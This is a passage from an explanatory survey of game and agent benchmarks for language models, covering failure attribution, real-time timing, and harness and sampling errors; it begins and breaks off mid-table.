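| Connect 4 | Can you win at once? Can your opponent? | 0.25, 0.10 |
| Othello | Can you take a corner? Where can you wedge a piece between two stable enemy pieces on the edge? | 0.87, 0.02 |
| Checkers | Which moves make a king? Which moves lose a piece for nothing? | 0.53, 0.01 |
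| Pong | Which way is the ball moving? Where will it reach your paddle's line? | 0.95, 0.89 |
| Surround | What is in the four cells around you? Which moves are open? Which lead to at least ten free cells? | 0.77, 0.76, 0.10 |
| Texas hold'em | How likely is your private hand to win? What is your best five-card hand? | 0.95, 0.75 |
| Negotiation | What is the other player's offer worth to you? What is your own? | 0.42, 0.46 |

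In one tic-tac-toe game, Llama-3.1-70b, prompted only to think step by step, placed its mark in a corner and said this gave the opponent no immediate chance to win. In fact, another corner would have won the game for whichever player took it. The model found that corner when the prompt included the two questions.

Lin and colleagues tested 17 models, with 20 matches in each game for every pair. The outcome score below is the average result, from −1 for losing everything to 1 for winning everything, and the sub-problem score is the average over all questions:

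| Model | Outcome | Sub-problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-405b | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Jamba-1.5-large | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Reka Flash | −0.31 | 0.15 |
| Random moves | −0.40 | – |

Across the 17 models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.92, which supports the claim that the questions measure something important about good play. In Texas hold'em alone, the correlation is only 0.32. Lin and colleagues found one reason in the records of Llama-3.1-70b, which bet aggressively and lost all its chips when it mistook two pair for a full house. In the sub-problem score, this mistake counts as one wrong answer among many, although it can lose more chips than all the others together.

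In Pong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best sub-problem score (0.97) but an outcome score of only 0.12. It predicted the ball's position accurately but kept trying to centre the paddle on it, although the prompt advised using the paddle's corner. Because the game skips frames, exact centring was sometimes impossible, and the paddle swung back and forth and missed. Correct answers to the sub-problems therefore don't guarantee a good move, and GAMEBoT doesn't grade the move itself.

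The score also depends on whether a model reports its answers properly. In a later test on Connect 4, DeepSeek-R1 beat Gemini 2.0 Pro 7 games to 3 and tied o1-preview 8 to 8. But DeepSeek-R1's sub-problem score was 0.18, the same as GPT-4o's, while o1-preview scored 0.85. Lin and colleagues explain that DeepSeek-R1 often left out intermediate results or wrote them in a form that was hard to interpret.

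Two questions also lower every model's average without separating the models, because no model scored above 0.05 on the second Othello question or above 0.03 on the second Checkers question. The prompts also teach strategy. GPT-4o with these prompts won 14 of 20 tic-tac-toe games and drew one against a copy of itself that had only a generic prompt. GAMEBoT therefore measures how well a model plays with strategy advice, which may differ from how well it plays without it. Lin and colleagues list other limitations: their prompts are hand-written, the games are small, and the output limit of 4,096 tokens left room for only two or three questions per move.

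### Reference moves from solvers

In small games, a program can grade each move. GPT-4o lost 18 of 20 tic-tac-toe games against minimax, a program that examines every possible continuation, and drew the other two. Tic-tac-toe is a draw with perfect play, so if the program searched to the end and never erred, GPT-4o made exactly one move in each lost game that turned a draw into a loss. The paper's results don't show which moves these were, but the same program could find them.

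A solver's grade assumes that the opponent will play perfectly from now on, whereas regret compares a choice with the best reply to what the opponent actually did. This makes the grade independent of the opponent's luck or skill, but it misses some good decisions. In a lost position, all moves get the same grade, even if one sets a trap that most opponents would fall into.

Hidden information makes single decisions harder to judge. Good poker players vary their moves, so a bluff can't be right or wrong by itself. As with exploitability, researchers would have to estimate how often the agent bluffs in each situation. Large games like StarCraft II also have no exact solver, so researchers can only compare the agent's moves with those preferred by stronger players, which may also be mistaken.

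### Asking a model to find the mistake

Tasks such as fixing a bug have no solver, so researchers have a language model read the record of a failed run and name the step that caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes step accuracy, which is how often the model names the right step, from agent accuracy, which is how often it names the right agent in a team. Naming the right agent is easier because each agent acts many times.

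Judges can be much better at identifying the agent that caused a failure than the step where it went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), judges that read the whole record at once named the right agent in 51% to 55% of cases and the right step in 4% to 14%. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9% on records from hand-crafted teams. High accuracy in naming the agent is therefore weak evidence that a judge understood the failure.

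In *FALAT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 alone found the step in 38.8% of records from automatically generated teams and 18.9% of those from hand-crafted teams. Searching back through the dependencies between steps raised the best results to 46.0% and 29.1%.

Training can help more, but the results need to be compared with a simple baseline. The trained model in *RecordRoute* (2026) found 82.0% of errors in task benchmarks that it had not seen in training. On unseen agent frameworks, its overall accuracy was 49.0%, while a rule that always blames the last step would have scored 49.4%. The model still did better than an earlier trained method on seven of the eight frameworks.

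Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as the mistake. *AgentAtlas* (2026) reports that judges do much better when an answer one step away also counts as correct, and suggests that some models name the observation that reveals an error instead of the decision that caused it. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), an error is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, assuming the rest of the run went well. Turn 3 in the stick game fits that definition, but in a long task nobody can observe what would have happened without the error.

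Rahman and colleagues use a definition that doesn't require this. They count a step as an error if the agent commits to something that is wrong on the evidence available at the time and leads away from every path to a solution. In their data set, Traverse, two people marked the first error in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement on the step was fairly high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The best of six frontier models found the step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

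A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on these labels did better than the large ones. Using it to choose among an agent's attempts raised success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 81.8% to 90.2%. But about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point, and agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake.

### Restarting the agent

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested whether such labels point to the causes of failure. They define the value of a run after step t as:

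V(h_t) = probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from history h_t with its remaining steps

To estimate V, they rebuilt the exact state of the software after a given step, let the agent continue from there many times, and counted the successes. In one run, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded from the state before a step and none of 32 from the state after it, so V fell by 0.28. The decisive step is the one where V falls the most.

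They did this for 47 failed runs of a Qwen agent on real software bugs, with about 331 continuations per run. Four OpenAI models also marked the first mistake in each run, using Traverse's rules. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66% of the marked steps, and only 7 of the 188 answers identified the decisive step. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

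The labels were also a poor guide to when to restart the agent. Shen and colleagues calculated that the agent's success rate would rise from 44% to 57% if it were restarted once a fresh start was clearly more likely to succeed than continuing. Restarting it where a judge had marked a mistake would lower the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points.

The two standards measure different things, so these results don't prove that the judges were wrong about what a mistake is. In most decisive steps (81%), the agent only reads something, such as a file. Under Traverse's rules, passive reading is an error only if the agent also commits to a wrong idea. But a sensible search can still lower the chance of success if it turns up a misleading file. V measures the damage to this particular agent, and a stronger agent might have recovered.

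The decisive step is also hard to pin down. In simulated repetitions, the full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time, and in 30 of the 47 runs the chance of success fell gradually over several steps. A benchmark that requires one exact step will therefore often reward agreement with a convention. The point after which the agent almost never succeeds is more stable, and Shen and colleagues were able to identify it for all 47 runs.

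### Reading intent from written reasoning

Several of these methods treat a model's written reasoning as a record of why it acted. For its largest error category, GTBench compares the plan in that reasoning with the move, and DSGBench's tracker takes goals from the same kind of text. If a model chooses a move first and then writes a plausible justification, what looks like a failure to carry out a plan may not be one.

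In *Strat-Reasoner*, He, Lai and colleagues (2026) build this assumption into training. They reward a model for guessing its opponent's intent and treat the opponent's own written statement as the correct answer. Their separate reward for predicting the opponent's next move is safer because the move can be observed. They point out that a bad result can come from faulty reasoning or a poor choice of action, and that the result alone doesn't show which.

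Researchers can test an agent's stated reason for a move by changing the position. If the agent writes that it moved to block a threat, they can remove the threat and see whether it still makes the same move. Such tests are becoming more important because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Solvers and restarts don't rely on stated reasons because they measure the consequences of actions.

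## Real-time play, turn-based play and episode length

A good decision can fail because it comes too late, but a benchmark can show this only if the environment keeps changing while the agent chooses. Of the eight benchmarks, only DSGBench seems to have games that can run this way, and its scoring makes their results hard to interpret. Newer benchmarks run the same tasks with and without pausing while the agent chooses, which separates failures caused by slow replies from those caused by bad decisions.

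### Four kinds of timing

| Kind | While the agent chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | Nothing changes until the player to move has moved | Connect-4, Stratego |
| Simultaneous | Nothing changes until every player has chosen | Prisoner's dilemma, Diplomacy |
| Paused real-time | The harness freezes a game that would normally keep moving | StarCraft II with a pause for each reply |
| Real-time | The game keeps moving | StarCraft II without the pause |

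Players can choose simultaneously without time pressure. In Diplomacy, seven players write orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect together. The armies and fleets don't move while a model is deciding, even if it takes an hour.

A real-time game that pauses for every model call is effectively turn-based. As in chess, the position doesn't change while the agent chooses its action. Without the pause, the game continues while the model computes its reply. At 60 frames a second, a model that takes two seconds to reply misses 120 frames, so its action is based on an outdated scene.

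*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an action's age as the time from observation to action. This includes the model's response time and any further wait before the game applies the action. In one of the paper's Snake games, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. Turning left was safe when the model saw the board, but the reply took 824 milliseconds. By then the snake had moved down, and the turn led it into a deadly decoy.

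A game can set a deadline for each move even if nothing in the game changes while the model decides. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from DSGBench's) includes the board game Gomoku with a limit of ten seconds per move. In one game, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the deadline but kept checking coordinates and ran out of time after 12.5 seconds.

### The ticks for AgentBench and AgentGym

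In the March 2025 table, AgentBench and AgentGym have ticks for "real-time and turn-based". Both have tasks that pause until the agent acts, but neither seems to have one that continues while the model is computing its next action.

AgentBench's card game is turn-based, and its databases, shops and simulated houses change only when the agent acts, so Pan and colleagues class it as serial, meaning that it advances after each response. The Linux terminal comes closest to an exception because its clock keeps running, but its tasks are to answer questions or change files, and the right answer will normally be the same a minute later.

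Web browsing is another possible exception. *FD-Bench* (Zhu, Zheng and Jin, 2025) notes that AgentBench and AgentBoard include it and that websites can change on their own. Live websites can, but AgentBench takes its browsing tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded pages.

AgentGym's mazes, word games, household tasks and tool tasks also wait for the agent to act. Xi and colleagues describe exploration in AgentGym as "real-time", which may explain the tick, but they seem to mean that the environment returns feedback as soon as the agent acts. The DSGBench team's revision replaced this column, which removed the problem.

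### DSGBench's modes and measures

Tang and colleagues offer synchronous and asynchronous modes for StarCraft II and Street Fighter III. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) defines a synchronous environment as one that stays static while the model reasons. By that definition, synchronous mode pauses these real-time games while the model reasons, and asynchronous mode lets them keep running.

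The score for real-time decisions uses StarCraft II in both modes and Street Fighter III in asynchronous mode only. It combines five measures:

| Measure | Game | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | StarCraft II | Actions / minutes of game time |
| Effective actions per minute | StarCraft II | Effective actions / minutes of game time |
| Attack hit rate | Street Fighter III | Successful hits / attacks |
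| Super move hit rate | Street Fighter III | Successful super moves / super moves tried |
| Health change rate | Street Fighter III | (Final health − initial health) / seconds |

The StarCraft II prompt asks for five actions per reply. If the game keeps running while the model thinks, a model that replies every 10 seconds can reach 30 actions per minute, while one that makes the same choices every 20 seconds reaches 15. If the game pauses for each reply, thinking time doesn't affect the rate, so rates from the two modes aren't directly comparable. A high rate also isn't necessarily good, because it includes useless actions. The second measure is meant to count only effective actions, but its formula doesn't specify what makes an action effective.

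Hit rates favour fighters who attack rarely. A fighter who lands both of two attacks scores 100%, while one who lands 30 of 50 scores 60% but probably does far more damage.

The health measure can rank a loser above a winner. Suppose two fighters in separate matches each start with 160 points of health. One loses 100 points but wins in 20 seconds, for a rate of −5 points per second. The other loses all 160 points over 80 seconds, for a rate of −2 points per second.

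### Llama's lead over GPT-4o

Llama-3.1-70B scored 66.35 for real-time decisions and GPT-4o scored 40.47. Tang and colleagues suggest that model architectures may suit particular cognitive tasks. But they queried GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure and Llama through DeepInfra, so the hardware and the load on it probably differed too.

Their estimated run times offer a rough check on the role of speed:

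| Model | Real-time score | Street Fighter III | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.35 | 15 hours | 180 hours |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.32 | 15 hours | 100 hours |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.45 | 15 hours | 75 hours |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 46.97 | 20 hours | 120 hours |
| GPT-4o | 40.47 | 20 hours | 90 hours |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.99 | 15 hours | – |

Among the five models with times for both games, the three fastest in Street Fighter III all scored higher than the other two, which fits the idea that speed matters. In StarCraft II, however, Llama-3.1-70B took twice as long as GPT-4o. The time estimates multiply the number of rounds by the average response time, so the longer run could be due to slower replies or more rounds.

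The number of actions in each reply may matter too. The Street Fighter prompt asks for a list of moves without fixing its length, and the replies in the paper's examples contain three to seven moves. A longer list can keep the fighter moving while the model prepares its next reply, but it also commits the fighter to moves that may no longer make sense by the time they are played.

Llama-3.1-8B has no run time for StarCraft II, presumably because it couldn't play the game. Its score of 36.99 would then come from Street Fighter III alone, yet that is only 3.5 points below GPT-4o's. Tang and colleagues also write that open models often failed to respond to rapid changes in StarCraft II, but an open model has by far the highest real-time score.

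The 26-point gap is therefore between two complete systems, each including its model, host and prompt. It doesn't show that Llama had better judgement under pressure. Separate scores for the two modes would help, because if the lead disappeared when the game was paused, that would suggest that it came from speed.

### FD-Bench's burning room

In FD-Bench, a model must find a way out of a room, drawn as a grid, while fire spreads. This is different from real-time play, though the two are easy to confuse. In one example, the fire expands by one square every two rounds, which lengthens the shortest path from 8 steps to 10.

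The environment changes on its own, but in rounds:

s_{t+1} = T₂(T₁(s_t, d_t), a_t)

Here s_t is the state, d_t is the rule for how the fire and other moving things change, and a_t is the agent's action. T₁ moves the fire, then T₂ moves the agent. The formula doesn't include thinking time. The model sees the first six rounds and gives its whole path in one answer, so the fire doesn't advance while the model thinks.

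These are the shares of the 500 scenarios in which models found a safe path:

| Model | Static room | Spreading fire |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 80.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 74.8% | 8.8% |
| Six other models | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 0.4% |

Only the first two rows are very informative, because the other models could hardly solve the static version. Some of the drop may also come from longer paths. Zhu and colleagues kept only scenarios in which the changes alter the length of the shortest path, and GPT-4's success fell from 8.8% at the easiest level to 1.0% at the hardest. But an extra step or two seems unlikely to explain a fall of 66 points.

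They attribute the drop mainly to trouble working out complex rules and predicting several steps ahead. Indeed, GPT-4 identified the fire's rule only 21% of the time. But in the path-finding test, it succeeded in only 13.4% of cases even though it was given the correct rules and predictions. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in using a correct forecast to find a safe path.

### Benchmarks that control the clock

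Researchers can measure how much slow thinking hurts an agent's performance by keeping the task the same and changing the time pressure. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) introduces three games for this purpose, Freeway, Snake and Overcooked. It compares reactive agents, which think briefly, with planning agents, which think at length. An agent that combined both approaches did better than either type as the games became harder and faster.

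Realtime-Bench has 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction, and 20 games. Tang, Yang and colleagues run them under three clocks. The wall clock keeps the environment moving during the model's actual response time, and the paused clock stops it. The token clock replaces response time with the length of the response:

delay = n / (B × f)

n is the number of tokens the model generates, including its hidden reasoning, and f is the number of observations per second. B is the number of tokens that fit between two observations. In the main test, f is 1 and B is 64, so a reply of 640 tokens costs ten seconds whichever company runs the model.

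At high reasoning effort, the results for two models were:

| Model | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Both models could do most of the tasks, but not in time. Faster servers alone would probably not fix this, since the gap remains large under the token clock, though its size depends on the token rate. At low effort, Claude succeeded in 30% of tasks at 32 tokens per second, 44% at 64 and 62% when tokens took no time. The token clock leaves out the time a model needs to read a screenshot, and it assigns the same time to a token from a large, slow model as to one from a small, fast model.

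More reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the clock was paused. Under the token clock, it raised Kimi-K3's score from 24% to 36% but lowered Claude's from 44% to 30%. GPT-6 Astra did best under the wall clock, scoring 44%. It succeeded in 52.2% of web tasks, compared with 7.3% for people, who may have needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. In the games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time and Astra succeeded 31.7% of the time. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents acted every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds.

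Pan and colleagues also vary the speed of the game. Their benchmark has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, and scores progress from 0 to 100. They compare GPT-6.1 Sol with Jev, a decision model, which picks from a list of options instead of writing text. The table shows averages over the six types:

| Model | Mean response time | Paused | Normal speed | 1.5 times | Twice |
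|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.0 seconds | 43.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Jev | 0.5 seconds | 28.3 | 13.5 | 10.9 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1 Sol plays better than Jev when it has enough time, but worse when it doesn't. A benchmark that tested only one of these conditions would show only one of these results. In River, a flying game that runs at 60 frames a second, GPT-6.1 Sol's median reply took 9.3 seconds, or 558 frames.

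The ten decision models all replied in under a second on average, but their scores ranged from 1.7 to 16.6, so speed alone doesn't guarantee a high score. The differences in score come at least partly from the quality of the models' choices.

Average response times can also hide the slow replies, which matter most. At 1.5 times normal speed, the snake moves every 444 milliseconds. About 95% of Jev's replies in Snake took no longer than that, yet its score fell from 15.0 to 2.5. A single late reply can end the game, though not every one does. If 5% of replies are late, independently of one another, the chance of making 100 moves without a late reply is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

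The action interface can reduce the effect of delay. In Bird, where the player flaps through gaps between pipes, Jev chooses a whole schedule of flaps that continues until its next reply. It scored 7.1 live and 6.9 paused. Pan and colleagues suggest the schedules are one reason its live score was no lower, though they didn't test this separately.

Slow reasoning can still be useful if it happens before the game. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures between games, try out corrections in paused games and write instructions. With these instructions, Jev's average rose from 13.5 to 24.2 without any help during play. The same instructions raised the average of another model, StartLux 4B, from 12.2 to 25.1, but about four fifths of that gain came from one game, Temple.

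### Long episodes and long-range planning

Episode length is separate from whether a game runs in real time or in turns. The longest game in DSGBench, Stratego, takes about 1,270 steps and is turn-based, while the shortest, Street Fighter III, can run in real time. Episodes in the general suites typically last a few dozen steps at most.

The number of steps in an episode depends on what counts as a step. At 60 frames a second, one 99-second round of Street Fighter III has 5,940 frames, but a model that needs ten seconds per reply makes only nine complete decisions, and one that needs two seconds makes 49. In real-time play, an episode may therefore contain more decisions just because the model is faster.

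An episode with many steps does not necessarily require long-range planning. SmartPlay's rock-paper-scissors lasts 50 rounds, but once the agent knows the opponent's habits, the best move is the same in every round. FD-Bench requires only one reply, but the agent may have to plan ten moves ahead to give a good one.

Weak play can also make a game longer. In the Stratego game that Tang and colleagues print, the two sides lost 20 pieces between rounds 642 and 1,200, about one every 28 rounds. Players can add hundreds of rounds by moving pieces back and forth, though some of the moves in this game may have been careful manoeuvres.

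Long episodes may also test memory, but a repeated mistake doesn't prove that the agent forgot something. In a Diplomacy game from the same paper, Turkey keeps disbanding units while other powers build theirs. Tang and colleagues suggest that memory limits may be responsible. But this version of Diplomacy awards welfare points to players who keep fewer units than they could support, and Turkey's total rose from 0 to 6, so the agent may have been following the scoring rule.

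A more direct test of how much planning a game requires would compare two search programs playing it, one that looks one move ahead and another that looks ten. If they did equally well, the game would require little planning over that range, however long it lasted.

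## Errors from prompts, parsers and small samples

Even a well-designed benchmark gives wrong results if the harness records moves that the model never chose. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found thousands of such moves in their own benchmark and withdrew several main findings they had published earlier that year.

### An audit of 1,855 games

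In February 2026, seven models played 1,855 matches of four games and an auction. In Strategic Claim, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. Each player also sets a threshold and automatically challenges any claim at or above it. A challenger takes 4 points from a bluffer but loses 2 to an honest opponent. The other games are a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players try to say the same word, and Text-Dixit, in which one player gives a clue and predicts how confident the partner will be in guessing its meaning.

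Pechon-Elkins and Chun limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, including hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 often used them all before it began its answer and returned nothing. Instead of reporting an error, the parser filled in a fixed move:

| Game | Move the parser filled in | Share of Kimi K2's moves | How it looked in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Claim | Claim 1, challenge any claim of 5 or more | 99.5% | A player who never bluffs |
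| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 78% | A ruthless player |
| Auction | Bid half the item's value | 89% | A perfect bidder, since this is the equilibrium bid |

The first version of the paper credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing". The missing answers gave it a high rating because the model's opponents mostly cooperated, and a player who defects against cooperators finishes ahead.

The errors also affected models that had answered every time. Easy wins against the parser's moves raised the other models' Strategic Claim ratings by 43 to 176 points, and losses to the automatic defector lowered their prisoner's dilemma ratings by 116 to 144. In Strategic Claim, the gap between the best and worst models fell from 626 points to 136 when the comparison included only the five models with enough real moves.

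Only four models have enough real moves in both Strategic Claim and Text-Dixit to compare their ratings. The correlation across these models is −0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.96 to 0.85, so the data can't show whether models that bluff well are worse at understanding a partner. The first version also reported a correlation of −0.95 between the two games, which suggested that they are.

### The wrong target for bluffing

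Another withdrawn finding was that the models' bluffing approached the equilibrium rate. The first version gave the equilibrium rate as 0.340 for players with a number of 3 or less, close to the models' recorded rate of 0.344 in the last two rounds, but two separate errors produced this match.

The first was in the target, which Pechon-Elkins and Chun had derived from payoffs that differed from those in the program. With the real payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which players with a 1 claim 5 or 6 equally often, players with a 2 claim 3 or 4 equally often, and everyone else is honest. Claims of 6 then come from all players with a 6 (1/6 of players) and half of those with a 1 (1/12), so one in three is a bluff. The average gain from challenging such a claim is:

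1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 2 = 0

Challenging is therefore as good as accepting, so players can mix the two in equilibrium. Players with a 1 or 2 always bluff and players with a 3 never do, so the bluffing rate among players with these low numbers is 2/3. The bluffing rate among all players is 1/3, which is close to 0.340 only by coincidence.

The second error was in the data, where the parser had recorded empty replies as honest claims. These replies made up 268 of the 806 decisions recorded for players with low numbers in the last two rounds. The other 538 were real decisions, and about 277 of them were bluffs, a rate of 0.515.

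### Three wordings of one game

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also had two models play Strategic Claim against copies of themselves with three versions of the prompt. The original describes a game of claims and challenges, the formal version reads like an academic paper, and the minimal one gives little more than the payoffs. These are the bluff rates for players with low numbers, over ten games per version:

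| Model | Original | Formal | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Claude Haiku bluffs about seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini with the original wording, but GPT-4o-mini bluffs at least as often as Claude Haiku with either of the other two wordings. A benchmark that used only one wording could therefore make GPT-4o-mini look unusually honest or like a frequent bluffer, depending on which one it used.

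The cause of the change is unclear because the versions differ in more than style. Only the original uses the word "bluff" and gives an example of bluffing. The other two show the range of legal claims for the player's current number, which may draw attention to the option of claiming more.

The first version of the paper reported a bluff rate of exactly zero for both models in both new wordings. The analysis program looked for the moves in a field that was empty for these prompts and reported the missing data as 0.

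A 2024 study cited by Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found that changes to spacing, capital letters and separators moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

### Findings that survived the audit

The models differ greatly in how often they bluff. Among the five with enough real moves in Strategic Claim, bluffing rates for low numbers range from 0.11 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.73 for Claude Haiku. These rates hold only for the original prompt, but every model received that prompt.

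The finding of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also still held. Among real replies, the cooperation rate stayed between 89% and 95% throughout the 15 rounds, while the rate first reported had fallen to 76% because it included automatic defections.

Game theory predicted individual choices poorly. A single bluff rate fitted to each model predicted new decisions at least as well as the equilibrium or a model of noisy choice (quantal response equilibrium). For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3, the equilibrium's average bluff rate of 2/3 predicted decisions about as well as the fitted rate, but the equilibrium was wrong about which numbers they would bluff with. Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, whereas in equilibrium a player with a 3 never bluffs.

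Pechon-Elkins and Chun could correct their results because they had kept the model's raw replies and could compare them with the recorded moves. If a benchmark stores only the moves, researchers can't tell whether the model chose a cautious move or returned an empty reply that was recorded as one.

### Dropping, replacing or penalizing an invalid move

Every benchmark needs a rule for replies that contain no legal move, and the rule affects what the score means. Suppose an agent plays 100 matches. It makes only legal moves in 80 of them and wins 48 of those. In the other 20, it sends an invalid move at some point:

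| Rule | Win rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the match | 48/80 = 60% | How well the agent plays when its output is usable |
| Count the match as a loss | 48/100 = 48% | How well the whole system works, including its formatting |
| Fill in a fixed move (suppose this wins 2 of the 20) | 50/100 = 50% | A mixture of the agent and the fixed move |
| Ask again (suppose the agent then wins 9 of the 20) | 57/100 = 57% | How well the agent plays with a chance to correct itself |

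Scores under the first two rules measure different things, and a benchmark can reasonably use either rule. But dropping matches can inflate an agent's score, because invalid moves may be more common in difficult positions. Filling in a move is the hardest rule to defend, because the result then depends on a programmer's choice that has nothing to do with the agent.

GTBench seems to use the first rule. Duan and colleagues ran 50 "valid matches" for each pairing and report that every agent completed at least 90% of its matches. An agent that completed exactly 90% would need about 56 matches to get 50 valid ones. If it won 25 of these and lost 25, its relative advantage would be 0. If it caused all six failed matches and they counted as losses, its advantage would be (25 − 31)/56 = −0.11. GPT-4's average advantage over GPT-3.5-turbo was only 0.13, so the rule could matter for close comparisons.

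GTBench also limited output to 1,024 tokens. This was probably less harmful in 2024, when the tested models didn't use long hidden reasoning. A reasoning model tested with the same limit today might often return nothing. If GTBench dropped those matches, the problem would show up in the completion rate but not in the score.

DSGBench penalizes invalid moves, which explains Llama-3.1-8B's scores of zero. Those scores don't show how the model would have played if it had chosen from a numbered list of legal moves.

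DECE, the Eurogame arena, gives agents such a list. For seven of its ten games, Zhang and colleagues also state that they turned off repeated requests and replacement moves in the software that runs the agents. This avoids the error in Strategic Claim, because the software doesn't choose moves for the model.

### Six wins in ten matches

Tang and colleagues ran ten matches per scenario in DSGBench. If an agent wins six of them, its win rate is 60%, but its true strength could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works fairly well for small samples, gives a range of plausible values:

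(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed win rate, n is the number of matches and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the same win rate in samples of different sizes, the results are:

| Wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 30 of 50 | 46% to 72% |
| 240 of 400 | 55% to 65% |

Winning six of ten matches doesn't show whether an agent is better or worse than its opponent. If the two were equally strong and never drew, the agent would still win six or more matches 38% of the time. With 50 matches, as in GTBench, the 95% confidence interval for a 60% win rate is about half as wide but still includes 50%.

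Most DSGBench scores combine several measures and scenarios, so they should be steadier than a single win rate. Comparisons between models in one game are the least reliable, because they are based on ten matches each.

The intervals also assume that matches are independent. Duan et al. and Tang et al. both set the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, to 0.2. At this low setting, two models may play almost the same game many times, and 50 such matches provide less information than 50 different ones.

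Small differences in strength require many matches. A lead of 50 Elo points means winning about 57.2% of the time. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculate that detecting it from one pairing's results takes 356 games, using a cautious bound that requires:

n ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.072²) = 356

Each pairing played only 10 to 18 games of each type, so the study combined results from many pairings and made no claims about individual pairings.

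DECE shows how much noise can remain in a ranking. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly split each game's 48 matches at random into two halves and compared the rankings from each half. In Ark Nova the two rankings agreed fairly well, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.69, but in Splendor the average was only 0.18. The other nine games together predicted the Splendor ranking better (0.49) than half of the Splendor matches predicted the other half. This suggests that some apparent Splendor specialists were just lucky, although the comparison isn't quite fair because the halves contain fewer matches.

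Averages over all ten games are more reliable, but they still don't show which of the two leading entrants is better. Both entrants are based on GPT-5.6-Sol, and their averages differ by only 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval for the difference of −8.6 to 9.3 points.

### Games that models have read about

Running more matches doesn't help if a model has already seen the test's solution in training. The Tower of Hanoi, one of SmartPlay's six games, is a standard programming exercise whose solution appears in many texts, so a model that solves it may be planning or repeating a memorised solution.

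A different starting position would help separate memorisation from planning. With three disks, there are 27 legal arrangements, and the standard seven-move solution passes through only 8 of them. A model that has memorised this solution should do much worse from the other 19, while one that can plan should do about as well from any arrangement equally far from the goal.

Knowing about a game doesn't guarantee good play either. GPT-4 did slightly worse than people at the Tower of Hanoi in SmartPlay, and the models in GTBench lost to tree search even at tic-tac-toe. Familiarity can therefore raise a score without making an agent strong. This is one reason Costarelli and colleagues chose less familiar games for GameBench.

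Results on tests of social understanding also suggest that models can succeed largely by recognizing familiar tasks. In a false-belief task, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the model must say where the owner will look for it. GPT-4 solved 75% of one set of such tasks, but Pechon-Elkins and Chun cite a 2023 study by Tomer Ullman in which performance collapsed after minor changes to the tasks.

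Their own benchmark draws new secret numbers for each game of Strategic Claim, so a model can't recall the answer for a particular match, though it could still recognise the type of game. The benchmark's prisoner's dilemma uses the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and many texts about that game recommend cooperation. The high rate of cooperation could come from reasoning about the opponent, from such advice, or from both. Unfamiliar payoffs and a new story would make a better test.

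### The same model in two harnesses

In DECE's main tournament, Qwen3.8-Max scored 70.2% with the Qwen Code harness and 58.3% with OpenCode, but the two entrants faced different opponents. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran two smaller studies in Splendor and 7 Wonders. They compared the harnesses from the same starting set-up, in the same seat and against the same opponents. The scores are again the share of opponents that the agent finishes ahead of:

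| Study | Model | OpenCode | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
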